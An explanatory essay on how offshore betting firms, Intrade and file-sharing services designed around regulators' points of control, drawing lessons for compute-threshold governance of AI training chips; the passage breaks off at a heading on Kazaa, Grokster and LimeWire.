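# Technologies built to escape regulation, and what they predict for controls on AI computing power

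## What regulators need to reach, and why chips look reachable

Technologies built to escape regulation are services, networks and programs that governments find hard to control because of their design or location. Offshore betting companies, an early internet example, set up in small countries and took bets from customers in large ones. Intrade, a website in Ireland, let Americans trade on the outcome of elections. File-sharing programs let strangers copy music from one another's computers. Tor, a network of volunteer-run computers, hides which websites a person visits. More recently, developers have built betting and trading markets that run as programs on a blockchain, a record of transactions with identical copies on many computers.

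These cases now matter for artificial intelligence because several governments have tried to control the most powerful AI systems through the specialised chips needed to build them. Whether that can work depends on enforcement, which was also the problem in the older cases. To enforce a law, somebody has to fine a company, arrest a person, freeze a payment or switch off a machine, so that company, person, payment channel or machine has to be within the regulator's reach. Anything of this kind is a point of control.

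The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2003) applied the idea to data in *Internet Points of Control*. A file travels from its source through the source's internet provider, the large networks in the middle, and the recipient's internet provider before reaching the recipient. Anyone who wants to stop it must pick a target along that path, ideally one who is legally responsible and likely to comply. The source is the natural choice when it is a company. US law requires pornography businesses to keep records of performers' ages and to announce that they do so. A web search for the statute's number in December 2002 returned about 113,000 results, most of them apparently such announcements. Individuals who swap files by the thousand are much harder to pressure. Pennsylvania had therefore targeted the recipient's end of the path, with a law that let the state get court orders forcing internet providers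 to block illegal pornography.

Tim Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, looked at the same contest from the side of the people who would rather not comply. Suppose a driver gains $50 by speeding. The fine is $500 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, so speeding costs $100 on average and the driver obeys the limit. Then somebody sells a perfect radar detector for $40. The chance of getting caught drops to zero, speeding costs $40 in all, and the driver speeds. In general, people will pay for a way around a law when

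expected benefit > (expected punishment − the reduction that the device brings) + price of the device

Raising the speeding fine to $5,000 doesn't affect a driver with a perfect radar detector, because the driver never pays it. Wu argued that software can help people avoid the law in the same way. One programmer can write it and distribute it to millions of people who could never have organised to lobby for a different law.

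### Five points of control on one betting site

Zittrain's path follows only data. A paid service also depends on money and on the customer's phone or computer, so a fuller path has five points: operator, money, network, device and user. An ordinary betting site licensed by Great Britain's Gambling Commission has all five.

The company that runs a gambling site, called the operator, needs a licence to serve customers in Great Britain wherever it provides the gambling from, according to the Gambling Commission's *How we tackle illegal gambling* (2025). The regulator knows who the operator is from its licence application, and can take the licence away.

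Its money arrives through banks and card companies. The Gambling Commission's *Changes to licence conditions and codes of practice* (2020) bars licensees from accepting credit card payments for gambling, even through a business that passes the money on.

On the network side, the site needs a domain name from a registrar, a company to host its pages, internet providers to carry the traffic and, in practice, search engines to bring in customers. These companies are among the regulator's main tools against unlicensed sites, as the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) shows. The Commission gives such a site 48 hours to block British visitors, usually by geoblocking, which means refusing users whose internet address appears to be in a given country. It also writes to the registrar and the host, and asks Google and Bing to drop the site from British search results. Estimated traffic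 fell by 91% on average where a registrar blocked the domain (based on only eight domains), by 60% after geoblocking and by 30% after removal from Google. The Commission compared the month before each action with the three months after it, often took several actions against the same site, and did not count customers who moved to another illegal site.

Many customers bet on their phones, where a private company controls access to apps. The Nashua Telegraph's *As gambling apps grow, attention turns to app store guidelines* (2026) reported that Apple allows real-money gambling apps in its store only if they hold the necessary licences, work only in permitted places and are free to download. Apple enforces these rules by reviewing apps and removing those that break them.

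The last point is the user. Gambling sites must verify at least a customer's name, address and date of birth before letting them gamble, under a rule that SBC News' *Could affordability checks follow age identity verifications* (2019) described before it took effect. One purpose is to keep out children. Rhodes and Webster (2026) were still explaining to operators on the Commission's website how to do these checks well.

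Several of the five points depend on the company's licence. The licensed company must enforce the credit card ban and check identities, and Apple's reviewers rely on the same licence. If the regulator can no longer reach the company, it must find someone else, such as a bank or a registrar, to carry out each of these checks, or drop the check.

### Four ways to design around them

The technologies in the historical cases rest on four design moves, which builders can combine:

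- Placing the company abroad. The operator leaves the territory where the regulator can easily sue or arrest anyone. The customers stay at home, and so do their banks, phones and internet providers.
- Removing the central server. Users' computers find one another and exchange files directly, so no company stands in the middle. Copyright owners had always enforced their rights mainly against publishers, broadcasters and other firms able to distribute works on a large scale. Take those away, as Wu pointed out, and they can only pursue a multitude of individual users.
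- Hiding who communicates with whom. Messages pass through several relays, and no single relay knows both ends. The operator and the user still exist, perhaps in the regulator's own city, but the regulator cannot tell who they are.
- Letting software on a shared ledger enforce the rules. A program on a blockchain holds the stakes and pays the winners. No company needs to keep customers' deposits and no bank needs to move them, although people still tend to reach the program through a website that somebody runs.

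Another common way around a law is mimicry, which makes regulated conduct look like unregulated conduct while leaving it in plain view. Wu (2017), in *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, observed that the first internet entrepreneurs to test the law relied on concealment or geography, while the more successful ones after them relied on mimicry. "Social casino" apps, for example, imitate slot machines but use virtual coins, which puts them in a legal grey area. Because mimicry exploits the wording of a rule, a legislature can answer it by rewording the rule. New wording does little against the four design moves, because they make it hard for the regulator to find or reach someone.

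### Avoiding a law, and frustrating one by accident

Programmers may choose the same design to escape the law or for other reasons. Some removed the central server from file sharing because courts had punished companies that ran one. Others spread a service over many machines so that a fire or a power cut cannot stop it, or hide their users' identities because those users have good reason to fear exposure. Academics also had other reasons for the internet's design. In Zittrain's account, they designed it for quick, cheap and perfect copying, with no check on what people copied or who they were. It frustrated many laws that they had not been thinking about.

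An investigator may be unable to tell from outside whether someone spread out their servers for reliability or to avoid the courts. A company that wanted reliability will normally comply with a court order, since complying does little to reduce reliability, while someone avoiding the courts will redesign the system again. So the number of systems without a central server is a poor measure of how many people are trying to escape a rule.

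Avoidance is not always wrong. Wu compared some of it to tax evasion but argued that other cases have helped to end outdated laws. He thought the authorities should usually enforce those laws anyway, because an open fight gives the public a reason to reconsider them.

### Training, FLOP and compute thresholds

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through computing power, or compute. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of finding weights that work. To train a language model, a computer uses the current weights to predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Developers then usually refine the model with smaller rounds of training before they release it.

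All of this is arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, the total number of FLOP is roughly like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's performance, is like its speed. A chip about as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs around 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would keep one such chip busy for more than 300 years. A cluster of 20,000 would need about six days at full speed, and longer in practice, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

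Developers pay for more compute because increasing it, along with the amount of data and the size of the model, reduces the model's prediction errors in a fairly regular way, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chips improved much more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more of them.

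A compute threshold turns this into a legal test. Lawmakers choose a number of FLOP, and a developer that uses more than that to train a model takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. The EU's AI Act sets the number at 10^25. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and the test leaves out small companies and university researchers, who cannot afford runs of that size.

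Training compute is only a rough proxy for risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons to use a threshold only as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Better algorithms had been reducing the compute needed for a given result, with an effect like doubling the training compute every nine months. Refinements after the main training run could improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Specialised models in fields such as biology may be dangerous with far less compute. There was also no agreed way to count compute, because most estimates covered only the final run of the main training stage, while the EU law included the later refinements.

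*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European and American threshold rules relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Why chips looked reachable

A threshold helps only if a regulator can find the runs that cross it. The argument that regulators can find them comes mainly from Sastry and colleagues, who named four properties of AI compute in February 2024.

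AI computing power is detectable because training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. Some could still be hidden underground or inside other industrial plants, and satellite images of a data centre do not show whether its machines are training an AI model.

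Computing power is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, as a last resort by cutting the power. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same moment. By contrast, deleting the original of a research paper or computer program achieves nothing once people have downloaded it.

Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how fast each one runs, but nobody can measure an engineer's talent this way.

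Only a few firms control the production of advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics chips used in data centres. This information dates from 2020 to 2023, and Ansari warned in 2026 that the period in which so few firms control production was getting shorter.

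Sastry and colleagues also rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | High |

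The striking difference from the betting site is the device. Almost everyone owns a phone that can place a bet, so controls on phones can only screen a very large group of people. Very few organisations own enough chips to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, and even fewer companies make those chips. The operator is also easy to spot, because it is a company with staff, investors and an enormous electricity bill.

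That resemblance to a betting company could weaken. AI companies have begun to train single models across several data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan explained in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The same techniques would help someone split a large run into pieces too small to attract notice. Start-ups have gone further and trained smaller models on machines that volunteers and other outside owners contribute over the internet. Kryś and colleagues still expected the largest companies to keep their lead, because the new methods allow the chips to be spread across more places but do not reduce the number needed.

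The history of gambling, file sharing, Tor and blockchain markets is relevant to AI because it raises the question of whether frontier training is more like a betting company, which a regulator can find, or a shared file, which nobody can recall once people have copied it. The answer may differ by stage, because a training run needs a building full of chips but produces a set of weights, which is a file that can be copied.

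## Companies that moved abroad: offshore betting and Intrade

Moving abroad is the simplest of the design moves because the only technology a betting company needs is a telephone line or a website and a way to move money.

In the 1990s the most valuable customers for offshore betting companies were American. The Wire Act of 1961 bars betting businesses from taking sports bets by wire across state or national borders, and the US Department of Justice held that it covered every kind of online gambling. This kept the big American casino companies out of the market, as *Risky Business* (Laffey, 2008) explains, and start-ups abroad took it over. By 2005 online gambling brought in $13 billion a year worldwide, half of it from the United States.

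### How an offshore bookmaker worked

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 70,000 people, issued its first online gambling licences in 1996. By 2001 it had 93 licensed gambling organisations with 1,900 employees, and only tourism employed more people, according to *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009). The country had good fibre-optic connections, and the business was cheap to start. One online casino cost $1.5 million to develop and ran with 17 staff, while a resort casino in the United States could cost $300 million to build. Costa Rica, another popular base, let companies operate without any licence.

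Jay Cohen, a trader from San Francisco, moved to Antigua in 1996 and founded World Sports Exchange with other Americans. The best description of how it worked is in the Second Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. Jay Cohen, Defendant-appellant* (2001), a federal appeals court's ruling on Cohen's later conviction:

1. The company advertised on American radio and television and in newspapers.
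2. A new customer opened an account and wired at least $300 to it in Antigua.
3. The customer telephoned or went online to ask for a particular bet, and the company accepted it at once.
4. The company covered the bet from the customer's balance in Antigua, and typically kept a commission of 10%.

In one fifteen-month period, customers in the United States wired the company about $5.3 million. By November 1998 they had made 60,000 phone calls to it, more than 6,100 of them from New York.

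Police can raid a New York bookmaker's office, and a court can freeze its local bank account. World Sports Exchange kept its office and bank account in Antigua. Moving there put one of the five points of control on a licensed site, the operator, out of easy reach, along with every check that a regulator enforces through a licence. Offshore companies also had a legal theory to support this design. As Fiedler and Wilcke summarised it in *Der Markt für Onlinepoker 2013*, a study of the online poker market, the location of the server decides which law applies, so the customer in effect makes a virtual trip to the company's country.

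Much of the business was still in the United States. The company needed American media to carry its advertisements and American banks to send wire transfers. Its founders were American citizens, and the FBI could arrest any of them who came home.

### The conviction of Jay Cohen

Between October 1997 and March 1998, FBI agents in New York opened accounts with World Sports Exchange and placed bets by telephone and internet, which let them collect all the evidence they needed without going to Antigua. In 1998 federal prosecutors charged 21 US citizens connected with offshore gambling sites. According to Wohl, twenty of them pleaded guilty, had their cases dropped or stayed abroad as fugitives. Cohen returned to fight the charges. A jury convicted him on all eight counts in February 2000, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

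His appeal depended on where a bet happens. The Wire Act has an exception for information that helps people place bets, if betting is legal at both ends of the line. Cohen argued that his customers sent only information, because the company then placed the bet from an account in Antigua. He also argued that betting was "legal" in New York, since placing a bet there was not a crime.

The Second Circuit rejected both arguments on 31 July 2001. If a person in New York signals a bet and the company signals that it accepts, they have transmitted a bet, whatever the company calls the process in Antigua. New York law declares wagers unlawful, and an act can be unlawful even if nobody goes to prison for it. Cohen's belief that he was obeying the law did not matter, because he only had to know what he was doing.

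The ruling left some room for casino games. Another federal judge, in Louisiana, had decided in 2001 that online casino gambling did not violate federal law, and offshore casinos regularly cited that decision in their company documents.

World Sports Exchange stayed open throughout and was still in business when Laffey wrote in 2008. He concluded that Cohen's chief mistake was returning to the United States. In Tim Wu's formula, moving to Antigua cut the expected punishment almost to nothing, but only for someone willing to stay away for good.

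### Banks, advertisers and the London Stock Exchange

Because the companies were hard to reach, the Justice Department turned to the American firms they depended on. From 2003 it pressed card issuers to refuse gambling payments, and Citibank and American Express stopped handling them, partly because customers often disputed the charges. The gambling companies switched to e-wallets, which are accounts at a separate payment firm. Customers moved money from a card or bank account to the e-wallet and then to the gambling site, so the bank dealt only with the payment firm.

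The department also wrote to media companies about gambling advertisements. Google and Yahoo stopped accepting them, but some other companies did not. The gambling firms got around the refusals with "educational" sites that carried the same brand name and offered play without real money.

Meanwhile the offshore industry was becoming respectable. From 2001 to 2006, 14 firms that served the American online gambling market listed their shares on the London Stock Exchange. The largest, PartyGaming, reached a value of nearly £5 billion in 2005, more than British Airways. Most of these firms earned over half their revenue from Americans, and they knew the legal risk. SportingBet, a bookmaker, warned investors in its prospectus that its business might violate American federal law and that the people responsible could go to prison.

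Listing helped the firms raise capital and win customers' trust, but it also required them to publish their accounts and name their directors. In July 2006 the chief executive of one listed company, BetOnSports, told shareholders that the chance of Congress passing a law against the industry was "remote". That summer US authorities arrested executives of BetOnSports and another listed company as they changed planes at American airports, and BetOnSports shares never traded again.

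### The 2006 law on payments

Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in September 2006, attached to a port security bill. The Senate never debated the Act. It made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most forms of payment for unlawful internet gambling. It also called for rules requiring banks and other payment firms to "identify and block" such payments, according to The Lawyer's *Bush's gambling ban flouts WTO commitments*. The Act created no new offence for customers who placed bets. It also did not settle which online gambling was unlawful, and poker companies went on arguing that their game was one of skill.

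The listed companies left the American market at once, because they could no longer openly serve Americans and stay on the stock exchange. PartyGaming lost 58% of its value in a day. By Laffey's count, the 14 firms were worth £9.5 billion on 30 June 2006 and about £3 billion a year later. Playtech, a gambling software company with the smallest stated share of American revenue in the group (38%), gained value over the same year. The other firms' losses show how much investors thought the American market was worth to them, but they don't measure how much less Americans gambled.

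There is less data on the gamblers. ComScore, a web traffic measurement company, found that American visits to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month. By June 2007 it was reporting large increases in American traffic to PokerStars, UltimateBet and Full Tilt Poker, which had no public shareholders and had decided to stay in the American market. Batt (2021) quoted the gaming lawyer Behnam Dayanim, who thought the Act had not even substantially reduced illegal online gambling. ComScore counted visits rather than money, so its figures cannot show how much of the gambling moved. Still, the evidence points to displacement, meaning that customers moved to other services. Those services were also harder to supervise than the companies that had left.

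Payments got past the blocking in several ways. In October 2007 UltimateBet was still recommending Visa and Mastercard to American customers. When a payment firm withdrew, another took its place. Three days after President Bush signed the Act, Absolute Poker, another site that kept serving Americans, announced that Congress had "no control" over its payments.

Over the next few years, however, the Act made those payments much harder to arrange. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that most American banks refused to handle the money, so the companies paid specialists to open accounts under false pretences. The specialists allegedly created hundreds of fake online shops, supposedly selling things like jewellery and golf balls, and passed poker deposits through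 them as purchases. Banks kept discovering the accounts and closing them.

By late 2009 the companies and their payment specialists had begun offering to invest in small, financially troubled banks if those banks would knowingly process poker payments. SunFirst, a private bank in Saint George, Utah, allegedly agreed in return for a $10 million investment, which gave the investors more than 30% of the bank. Its vice chairman took a $20,000 "bonus". *Payment Processor for Online Poker Companies Pleads Guilty* reports that Ira Rubin, one of the payment specialists, later pleaded guilty to disguising poker payments as purchases of clothing, jewellery and other goods.

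### The poker indictments of April 2011

On 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday, prosecutors in Manhattan published charges against eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. They also obtained a court order freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, seized five domain names and sued for at least $3 billion. Visitors to the poker sites saw an FBI notice.

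Evading the payment law had made the companies' legal position far worse. A violation of the 2006 Act carried up to five years in prison. The charge of conspiring to commit bank and wire fraud, which rested on the fake shops, carried up to thirty years, and the money laundering charge up to twenty. Prosecutors no longer had to rely on the disputed claim that poker was unlawful gambling, because lying to a bank about a payment can be a crime whatever the payment is for.

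Eight of the eleven defendants were outside the United States that day. Officers arrested two others in Utah and Nevada, one of them SunFirst's vice chairman, and expected the last to appear in court within days. Raymond Bitar, Full Tilt's chief executive, stayed free for more than a year, until agents arrested him at John F. Kennedy airport in New York on 2 July 2012. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced his arrest the same day.

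The companies left the American market without waiting for a trial. Five days after the seizure, prosecutors let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their .com addresses again, on terms they described in *United States Enters Domain-Name Use Agreements with Two Online Poker Companies* (2011). The companies could refund American players but not take deposits from them or offer them real-money games, and an independent monitor would check compliance. They could still serve the rest of the world. Both had large businesses in countries that tolerated them, so they had much to lose by fighting on in the United States. They had also already moved their foreign customers to European web addresses, so losing the domain names alone would not have stopped them for long.

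### How many players moved elsewhere

Displacement was weaker after April 2011 than it had been in 2006, and the sites still open to Americans gained few of the players that other sites lost. Garcia (2011), in *Prosecutions turn online poker into a shaky bet*, reported the first counts from PokerScout, a firm that tracks how many people are playing. The average number of people playing for money at any moment worldwide fell 22%, from more than 77,000 before the seizures to just over 60,000 in the days afterwards. Traffic fell 24% at PokerStars, 49% at Full Tilt and 45% on the network that included Absolute Poker. Bodog and CarbonPoker, which still took Americans, grew, but PokerScout's owner called their gains meagre beside the number of players who had stopped. GosuGamers' *Black Friday aftermath* put the growth at almost 25% for Bodog and 23% for the Merge network, both from small bases.

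Ingo Fiedler and Ann-Christin Wilcke of the University of Hamburg made a longer comparison. With PokerScout, they recorded about 4.6 million player accounts over six months in 2009 and 2010, and another 2.9 million over six months in 2013. They noted where each player came from and how much each paid the site in fees, then used the sites' market shares to estimate totals for the whole market. Before the indictments, the United States was the world's biggest online poker market, with 1.4 million active players who paid $978 million, according to *The Market for Onlinepoker*. The university's *Online-Poker-Markt schrumpft* (2014) reported that by 2013 the US market had shrunk by 97%.

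That figure comes from a preliminary version of the study. The researchers later corrected an error, which raised their world total for 2013 from $2.04 billion to $2.21 billion. Their second sample covered 55% of the market, so it may have missed Americans on small sites. The poker boom was also ending everywhere. Germany banned online poker but did little to enforce the ban, and its players' spending still fell by 62%, from $392 million to $150 million. If the American market had shrunk only as much as the German one, it would have been worth about $375 million in 2013, compared with about $30 million after a 97% fall. Some of the German fall probably came from the American exit, because players everywhere lost opponents, so the comparison if anything understates the effect of the indictments.

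The loss of opponents also helps explain why so few Americans moved to another site. Poker players play against one another, so a site with many players attracts more of them, and Fiedler and Wilcke found that this effect was strong. Once the three largest sites had closed to Americans, the remaining ones could offer only a few opponents. A sports bettor doesn't have this problem, since a single bookmaker with enough money can take the bet. The Hamburg result is therefore strong evidence about poker but much weaker evidence about offshore gambling in general.

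Full Tilt had not kept its customers' money in separate accounts, and when Americans asked for their balances back it could not pay. It became insolvent, and PokerStars bought it. Nevada, New Jersey and Delaware opened legal online poker sites at the end of 2013, but regulators refused PokerStars a licence because it had kept serving Americans after 2006. PartyGaming's PartyPoker had left the American market when the Act passed.

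Countries that licensed large private poker companies had much less trouble with offshore sites. Fiedler and Wilcke found that in 2013, 99.7% of French players, 99.5% of Spanish players and 73% of Italian players used a site licensed in their own country. Sweden licensed only a state company and did not enforce the law against its rivals, and that company had 34% of the players. These countries differ in other ways, but players seem to have had little reason to use offshore sites when they liked a legal one.

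### Antigua takes the United States to the World Trade Organization

Offshore companies also had a government's support. Mark Mendel, a lawyer in Texas, learned of Cohen's case and concluded that the United States was breaking the General Agreement on Trade in Services, in which it had promised to open its market in "other recreational services". Antigua hired Mendel, and in March 2003 it began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

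The United States replied that it had never meant the promise to cover gambling. The WTO panel had some sympathy with this but held that it had to go by the treaty's text rather than one country's private expectations. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body largely upheld the ruling. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals. But a country that relies on that defence must treat foreign and domestic companies alike, and the United States let some of its own companies take online bets on horse races.

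The United States kept its laws past the April 2006 deadline. In May 2007 it announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling, which no member had done before in response to a WTO ruling. WTO rules required it to compensate members harmed by the withdrawal, and it reached settlements with Australia, Canada, Japan and the European Union involving trade in other services, such as warehousing.

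Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States put the loss at $500,000. The WTO's arbitrator settled on $21 million. According to Wohl, the arbitrator started with two estimates of Antigua's lost gambling revenue, $304 million and $196 million a year. It reduced these to $164 million and $128 million because Antigua's share of the region's business was falling anyway. It then counted only horse racing, the subject on which the Appellate Body had faulted the United States, which cut the estimates to $18 million and $14 million. An allowance for market growth raised them to $23 million and $18 million, and the arbitrator rounded the average up.

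Antigua is so small that taxing American imports would hurt it more than the United States, so the WTO allowed it to stop protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks, up to the value of the award. Antigua announced in January 2013 that it would do so, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013), but it still had not by June 2014, according to the same outlet's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). In 2018 the American ambassador to the WTO said that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and turned down repeated offers. Antigua's ambassador to Washington answered that none of those offers came to even 1% of the damage. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that the United States had paid nothing by January 2025, and that an official in the Antiguan prime minister's office thought a settlement might take almost another generation.

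Antigua won its legal case, but its gambling companies gained almost nothing. The government could protect them from arrest in Antigua but could not make American banks process their customers' payments.

### Intrade

Intrade was an Irish company based in Dublin, not one that had moved abroad. It let customers everywhere, including Americans, bet on future events. Customers bought or sold contracts that paid a fixed sum if an event happened and nothing if it did not, so the price worked as an estimate of the event's probability. Journalists quoted these prices during American elections. In November 2012, they implied a 28.5% chance that the film *Argo* would win the Oscar for best picture.

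American law treats many such contracts as options, a type of financial product. The Commodity Exchange Act requires options on commodities, including gold and currencies, to trade on an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) unless an exemption applies. This rule covered a contract on whether gold would pass a certain price by December, even though Intrade called it a prediction.

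The CFTC first acted against Intrade's parent company, Trade Exchange Network, in 2005. Up to 40% of Intrade's customers were American then, according to the Associated Press (2012). The parent paid $150,000 and accepted an order to stop. According to The Regulatory Review's *Crackdown Forces Intrade to Drop Americans*, it agreed not to solicit American customers and to show them pop-up warnings that such trades were illegal. The site stayed open to Americans.

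On 26 November 2012 the CFTC sued both companies in federal court in Washington. It charged them with offering Americans options off a registered exchange from September 2007 to June 2012, on subjects that included gold, economic statistics and acts of war. It also accused them of falsely certifying each year that Intrade offered options only to "eligible" participants, a category meant mainly for wealthy investors and large businesses, when ordinary Americans were trading on the site. It charged the parent with breaking the 2005 order as well. The CFTC (2012) thanked the Central Bank of Ireland for its help with the investigation. American prosecutors could hardly have expected such help in Antigua.

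Within hours, Intrade announced that Americans could no longer trade and had until 23 December to close their positions. The ban covered every market on the site, including elections and film awards, although the lawsuit was about commodities and economic figures. The company also promised a new kind of exchange that would be legal in every country, including the United States.

Intrade never opened one, and in March 2013 it stopped trading altogether. Quartz's *Online prediction market Intrade shuts down, cites possible ‘financial irregularities’* reproduced the notice on Intrade's website, which gave a different reason. The directors had found circumstances that needed investigation and "may include financial irregularities". They wrote that Irish law obliged them to stop trading, settle all contracts and halt all banking transactions.

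The American case continued after the two firms had stopped operating. In 2015 Judge Royce Lamberth found that they had let Americans trade 5,503 illegal contracts. The parent had never blocked American customers from trading 2,027 of these, and it had lifted the block on others. The CFTC dropped the charge about false filings, and the companies returned almost $250,000 to American customers. In July 2018 the judge added a $3 million penalty, citing "brazen defiance" of the 2005 order, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018).

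The CFTC clearly caused Intrade to drop its American customers, since the company did so on the day of the lawsuit and blamed "legal and regulatory pressures". The regulator's part in Intrade's closure is much less certain. The directors did not mention the lawsuit in their closure notice, and the penalty came five years too late to have contributed. But losing its American customers must have hurt the business badly if they were still anything like 40% of the total. Their departure may also have exposed the irregularities, because a company that has to repay many customers at once soon finds out whether it has the money, as Full Tilt did, though nothing in the directors' notice confirms this. Most likely, the regulator weakened the company by closing the American market, and problems in Intrade's own accounts then made it shut down.

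The 2005 order had failed for seven years because the CFTC relied on the company to block its own customers. Intrade also held its customers' money, so a regulator or an accounting failure in one office could stop the whole market. Polymarket and other later prediction markets put the stakes on a blockchain instead.

### Offshore betting since the poker indictments

Federal prosecutors seized at least a dozen more gambling sites in the months after April 2011, according to Vixio's *‘Black Friday’ Crackdown On Illegal Gaming Cited As Effective Enforcement* (2025), and then mostly stopped. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting, and by 2025 thirty states had legal online betting. Offshore sites kept taking customers across the country.

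On 4 August 2025, 50 attorneys general, mostly of US states, complained in a letter to the Justice Department that federal action against offshore sites had been "extremely limited" since 2013 (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the department to get court orders blocking the sites, seize their domain names and servers, and work with banks and card companies to cut off payments. Prosecutors already had all of these tools in 2011. According to Vixio's report, the states wanted federal help because they lack the means to seize a website's domain name themselves.

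The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) replied on 10 September. It listed its legal powers, mentioned past prosecutions of illegal bookmakers, and noted that states could spend certain federal grants on the problem. It did not announce a new case against an offshore site.

States acting alone have had some success, mainly by sending letters. Michigan's gambling regulator sent more than 100 cease-and-desist orders between January 2024 and August 2025, and reported that many of the companies complied. BetOnline left Massachusetts after a similar letter. Bovada, one of the best-known offshore casinos and bookmakers, had withdrawn from 17 states and Washington, D.C. by March 2026, according to *Protecting the Legal Gaming Ecosystem* (Miller, 2026). Miller, who heads the American Gaming Association, which represents the licensed industry, credits the states' pressure. But Bovada had little to lose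 by complying, because it could leave a state that threatened it and keep taking bets in the others. We can therefore infer little from these withdrawals about how it would respond to a threat to its whole American business.

Nobody knows how large that business is. The association's 2025 estimate is that Americans bet $673.6 billion a year with illegal and unregulated operators, who keep $53.9 billion of it. Most of that $53.9 billion does not go to offshore companies, although Vixio's report described it as the offshore market's revenue. The association attributes $30.3 billion to gambling machines in bars and shops, $18.6 billion to illegal online casinos and about $5 billion to illegal sports betting, which includes local bookies.

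The numbers for sports betting are based on a survey of 2,454 adults, and the industry doesn't agree on them. *Completely Made Up Numbers* (Pempus, 2025) compares the association's figure for the illegal share of the market, 24%, with figures from two of its members. The owner of the bookmaker Circa told Missouri regulators that the share was 75%, and an official of the racetrack company Churchill Downs put it at 74%. The title quotes Nigel Eccles, a former chief executive of FanDuel, describing the industry's estimates. A high number helps licensed companies when they ask for enforcement against unlicensed rivals or ask a new state to legalise betting.

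The trend in the association's figures may be more reliable than the totals, provided it asked people the same questions each time. It found that the illegal share of sports betting fell from 36% to 24% between 2022 and 2025, as legal betting spread. Revenue at illegal online casinos rose by nearly 38% over the same years, and only eight states allow legal online casinos.

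## File sharing: removing the central server

Offshore bookmakers and Intrade handled their customers' money, so regulators could go after banks and accounts. People who copy music from one another pay nothing, so copyright owners needed a different point of control, and they started with whoever stored the songs.

The MP3 format shrinks a song to about a twelfth of its original size, which made it practical to send music over the slow connections of 1997. That year David Weekly put songs on a personal web page at Stanford University, and the page soon produced 80% of the traffic leaving the campus, according to *Resistant protocols* (2018), an essay on how file-sharing designs changed. Weekly and dozens of others took down their pages when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, asked them to. Enthusiasts then set up sites that only linked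 to songs on other people's servers. The RIAA found these harder to close, but users wasted a lot of time on dead links.

### Napster's index

Shawn Fanning created Napster, which appeared in June 1999, to get rid of the dead links. It worked like this:

1. The program on each user's computer sent Napster's servers a list of the songs stored there.
2. When somebody searched for a title, the servers looked through the lists of everyone online at that moment.
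3. The searcher's computer connected straight to a computer that had the song and copied it.

Napster's servers held only an index of songs, and the songs never passed through them. But running that index was enough for a court to hold the company responsible.

The American copyright statute does not say when one person is responsible for another's copying, so judges developed two rules (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Under vicarious liability, a business is responsible if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Contributory infringement, as lower courts then understood it, covered anyone who knew about the infringement and caused, encouraged or materially contributed to it.

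Napster fell under both rules. It could have removed titles from its index. Its own documents described user growth as a source of future revenue, and one by Sean Parker, a co-founder, mentioned the need to remain ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music". A judge told the company to stop the infringement or switch off its servers. Napster added a filter, but according to the essay this only helped prove that it could have filtered all along. The service closed in 2001, and the company went bankrupt.

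Programmers had already worked out Napster's protocol in 1999 and released OpenNap, software that let anyone run an index server. Many users moved to these servers when Napster closed. The RIAA sent takedown demands to the popular ones, and the number of users fell by 80% in less than six months. Spreading the index over many servers didn't help much, probably because the RIAA could still find each server's owner, and the owners had little reason to risk a lawsuit.

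### Kazaa, Grokster and LimeWire

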